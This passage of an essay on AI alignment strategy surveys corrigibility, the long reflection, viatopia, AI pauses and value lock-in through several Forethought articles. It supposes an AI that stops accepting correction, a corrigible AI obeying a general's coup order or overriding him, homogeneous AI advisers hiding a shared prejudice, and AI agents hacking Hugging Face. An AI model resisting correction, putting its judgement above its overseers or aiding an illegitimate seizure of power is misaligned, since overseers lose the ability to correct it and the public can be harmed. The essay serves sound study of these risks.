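A simple model shows why the edge of the basin matters. Suppose an AI is scored from 0 to 100 by how far its aims are from what the baker wants. Each round of correction halves the distance, and new mistakes then add 2 points. An AI that starts at 30 falls to 17, then to 10.5, and eventually settles near 4. But if an AI more than 40 points away stops accepting correction, one that starts at 45 never improves, and a single bad update of 15 points would permanently move the AI at 30 out of the basin. Engineers face the same problem with a space probe that they can reprogram only by radio, because they can repair almost any software fault except one that stops the probe from accepting radio commands.

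*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about a familiar process: engineers test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. The AI has to be corrigible because otherwise it has reasons to interfere with this process. If the basin is only this process, the AI won't move towards good values by itself. Improvement depends on the engineers and stops at the first problem they can't detect or understand.

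Owen Cotton-Barratt gives the AI a more active part in *Three types of automated alignment work*, which Forethought published in November 2026. He imagines an AI that wants to become more aligned and reflects on each change it makes to itself. It wouldn't need robustly good values at the start, just enough honesty with itself and enough care about being aligned that its changes tended to make it more aligned. He thinks this would be more like meditation than performing brain surgery on yourself. He admits that people would find it hard to be confident that the AI had started with enough honesty and care.

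Two other sources disagree about how much an AI must understand before it can be corrected safely. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out human values, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. For example, an AI advising the baker about opening a second shop must choose which facts to mention first. If the order would change her mind, the AI can't avoid influencing her, and it needs some idea of which influences she would accept.

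*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic because it aims only for AI that follows instructions safely, which it says tolerates far more error than getting an AI's long-term aims right. In its view, the important motivations are those that make an AI reject rogue actions, and it mostly favors AIs without long-term aims of their own. This may well be the easier way to keep mistakes fixable. But it gives up on value transfer, at least for now, because an AI with all the baker's values would also have her long-term aims.

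### Time to think

Corrigibility lets people correct an AI, but people may be wrong too. Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection" to address this. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a flourishing society would be for as long as necessary before doing anything irreversible. On one podcast in 2018, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on these questions for 10,000 years, and on another that year he suggested perhaps a million years.

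Estimates have since become much shorter, because AI might do a century's thinking in a decade or less. Stefan Torges, in the Forethought essay *How long is the long reflection?*, says researchers now seriously consider that weeks or months might be enough. He thinks this confuses learning facts with coming to value different things. AI can greatly speed up the learning. But suppose an AI simulates the baker's next thousand years and reports that she will end up wanting the universe to contain as much as possible of a particular crystal. She doesn't want that now, and hearing the prediction won't make her want it, because she would first have to live through whatever changed her mind.

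On this view, reflection takes only months if people hand over the part that changes their values. The baker could do that and let her simulated later self decide. But Torges points out that she would then have to live in the crystal world with her present values. He acknowledges that his argument is weaker if there are moral facts and learning them is enough to motivate people.

### A place to stop on the way

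MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one possible example. A society could aim for viatopia without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can see that a good education will keep her options open.

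MacAskill contrasts this with designing an ideal society and aiming straight for it. Every generation has had utopias that later generations usually found appalling. He also thinks fixing urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because superintelligence will bring many at once. For instance, people will have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and a list of problems doesn't show which should come first.

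MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed goods that people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. A society might want wealth, scientific knowledge, low risks of catastrophe and the ability to avoid wars, whatever future it prefers. MacAskill would add conditions that help it choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional. In the interview with Wiblin, he compared the aim to the American Constitutional Convention, which set a way of making decisions and left room for experiments without fixing the results.

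For value transfer, this means the baker's views on galaxies would matter less than whether she listens to people who disagree with her and gives up power when she should. But some of MacAskill's conditions are in tension. He wants a structure that is hard to overturn but flexible enough to correct itself, and a badly designed constitution might lock in the parts that need correcting.

### Dai's alternative

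Dai thinks the name "long reflection" makes the problem sound too easy, as if people only needed more time. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he argues that humans aren't yet safe enough to build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the model for its values. He says we are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad we are, and fall easily for flattery and plausible arguments. He also thinks we don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it.

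In the discussion of Wyeth's post, he said his preferred plan is to pause AI until people clearly understand how philosophical problems get solved, then build an AI that is extremely good at philosophy to help with alignment and related questions. He expects the pause to take at least several decades, and would probably want people to enhance human intelligence first. He is hopeful because humans have made moral and philosophical progress over a very long time without knowing how, and this may continue if nobody gains the power to stop it.

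Ord replied that he would endorse both ideas and saw them as parts of the same thing. He too wants to continue the messy process of improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and fears that formalising it could trap people in a mistake. But he wasn't entirely persuaded, and said he wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement.

Ord and Dai still disagree about whether safety or self-correction must come first. In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity must be safe from catastrophe before it reflects. Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has mostly finished correcting itself, because people with our faults might derail the process, lock in the wrong values or stop early out of overconfidence. If he's right, people would have to correct themselves while still exposed to the danger.

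### How long could a pause last?

Wyeth told Dai that a long pause with intelligence enhancement "sounds great", but that he didn't think a very long one was achievable. A government can watch a handful of giant companies, but as computers get cheaper, it would have to control more and more people to keep dangerous AI from being built, and eventually it would have to watch everyone with a good computer. For example, if the cost of a dangerous project halved every two years, one that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million after 20 years and $10,000 after 40.

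He also doubts that anyone knows how to build Dai's philosophical AI safely, unless it is in effect an upload. He sees his own plan as a form of intelligence enhancement. For instance, a person could run an emulation of herself for 20 seconds at a time to predict whether she would soon regret a step in her reasoning, and avoid the step if so.

Ord is more hopeful about the politics. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, he argues that a ban on superintelligence is possible and that the United States and China could agree on a treaty. Ord and Wyeth may both be right, because governments could sign such a treaty and still fail to enforce it for the full period Dai wants.

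Recent calls for a slowdown are much more modest. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face and caused other incidents in 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for developers to pace the frontier. At the end of October, Avi Parrack was still asking in a Forethought article whether the United States was in a position to do so. He defines pacing as running AI research below full speed, for example by limiting the computing power it uses, while companies go on selling AI. He thinks the United States is in a position to do this because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

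He estimates that a leading American company, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, might do research 1.9 times as fast. If the American company slowed to the Chinese company's speed, two years of progress would take nearly four. The extra time could be very valuable for fixing known faults and protecting AI systems from theft, but it is nowhere near enough to work out how philosophy works.

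### If the correctors change

Even if a pause succeeded, the people alive at its end would decide the future. After a 10,000-year reflection, they would be some 400 generations removed from us, and their values could have drifted much as an emulation's could. They might be wiser, or an attractive but mistaken ideology might have taken hold centuries earlier.

A temporary craze could be enough to end the reflection. If a movement as fierce as China's Cultural Revolution took power during a pause, it might abandon the pause and rush to build an AI with its own values. It wouldn't help that later generations would have rejected the movement. To have a 90% chance of completing 100 years of reflection, people would have to keep the annual risk of such an event below about 1 in 950. For 10,000 years, the limit would be about 1 in 95,000.

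People correct one another partly because they have different blind spots. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* credits much of society's moral progress to ideas spreading through a large network of people who point out each other's errors. The commenter worries that a few AI systems, each talking to huge numbers of people and tending to give similar answers, could dominate that network. If the baker and her sister both asked the same AI about experience machines, they might settle their disagreement without either of them finding a mistake.

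The same commenter considered tying the future to the values people hold in 2026, to guard against ideologies that would horrify us. This has the same drawback as Yudkowsky's Last Judge, since earlier civilisations could have used the same approach to preserve the duty of wives to obey their husbands.

### If somebody captures the controls

A corrigible AI obeys its correctors, so it will also obey anyone who takes their place. Tom Davidson gives an extreme example in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, published by Forethought in October 2026. A general who commands a corps of armed robots through an AI tells it that foreign agents have compromised the government and orders it to seize the Capitol and the White House. If the AI obeys, it may carry out a coup, but if it refuses, it puts its own judgement above that of the person in charge and might do the same when he is right.

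The example is harder if the general has a legal memorandum from the proper office but the AI thinks its reasoning is unsound. No simple rule about accepting correction will let the AI tell a corrupt official from an honest one whose reasoning it has misunderstood.

States have dealt with a similar problem in controlling nuclear weapons. Torges lists their safeguards in another Forethought article, *Single points of failure in military AI command*. States authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one person can reach, and may require more than one person to approve its use. Commanders have reason to want the first two safeguards, which also protect them, but they often resist the third because it restricts them. Shared control over an AI's values would probably meet the same resistance, and it would slow honest corrections as well as dishonest ones.

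### If rivals don't wait

Careful people also fall behind while they think, as do agents that check their successors. How much this matters depends on whether they can catch up. Jordan Stone's *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, another Forethought article, considers a leader that reaches space first and tries to keep others out.

The leader might add $49–73 billion to a rival's costs by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites, but that is only 5–7% of a trillion-dollar programme. Shooting down rivals' rockets would be far more effective, and setting up a system to attempt it might cost $150–390 billion. Stone's article gives about an 85% chance that an early start in space grows into a large lead that others could still recover from, and about a 5% chance that it lets the leader dominate everyone permanently.

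These rough judgements suggest that waiting would usually have serious drawbacks but not be disastrous. A 5% chance of losing the whole future is still a serious risk, so the case for waiting is much stronger if the main rivals wait together.

### How values get stuck

All three failures can end in value lock-in. This happens most directly when a powerful AI won't accept correction, like the probe that no longer responds to radio commands. A ruler could also lock in values deliberately. Human dictators die and their successors change things, but AIs could keep enforcing a dead ruler's laws, with resets like Shulman's to stop the AIs' values from shifting.

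It could also happen without anyone deciding on it. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to hand more of their decisions to AI advisers as they come to trust them. A few companies currently decide what those advisers are like, and their choices may set a precedent for superintelligence. If every adviser had the same small prejudice, even a society that kept its elections and free press could find the prejudice very hard to notice, because people would be asking the advisers whether anything was wrong.

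### Too soon or never

Waiting does harm even if nothing goes wrong. People will die of diseases that AI could have cured, and some resources in space will go to waste. For somebody who cares mainly about the distant future, the waste may be tiny. If each year's delay lost a billionth of the resources within reach, 10,000 years would lose 0.001% of them. The risk that the reflection fails matters much more.

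Suppose that fixing today's values would achieve 10% of the attainable value, a successful reflection would achieve 50%, and a failed reflection would achieve nothing. Reflecting then has the higher expected value as long as its chance of failure is below 80%. But someone who thinks goodness has a ceiling might put the first two figures at 90% and 95%, in which case reflecting is better only if its chance of failure is below about 5%.

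*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should give most important decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. It rejects both locking in current values and keeping humans in charge. The AIs' priorities could still change after the handover, but the handover itself may be impossible to reverse, and people would have to judge beforehand whether the AIs change their minds for good reasons.

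A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested never giving a final answer, so that society would always be on its way to becoming better. A society could still act under this approach. For example, it could end poverty while people still disagreed about what to do with other galaxies. Most decisions can be made without a final answer because people can revise them later. But a few can't be reversed, such as launching space probes that nobody can recall, and a society that never settled anything would have to avoid those decisions forever or make them by accident.

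People who wait to lock in their values can usually still do so later, but locking them in is permanent. This favours waiting when nobody else is forcing the decision. If a rival is about to lock in worse values, people may have to act before they are ready, and their best option may then be to fix as little as possible beyond what is needed to stop the rival.
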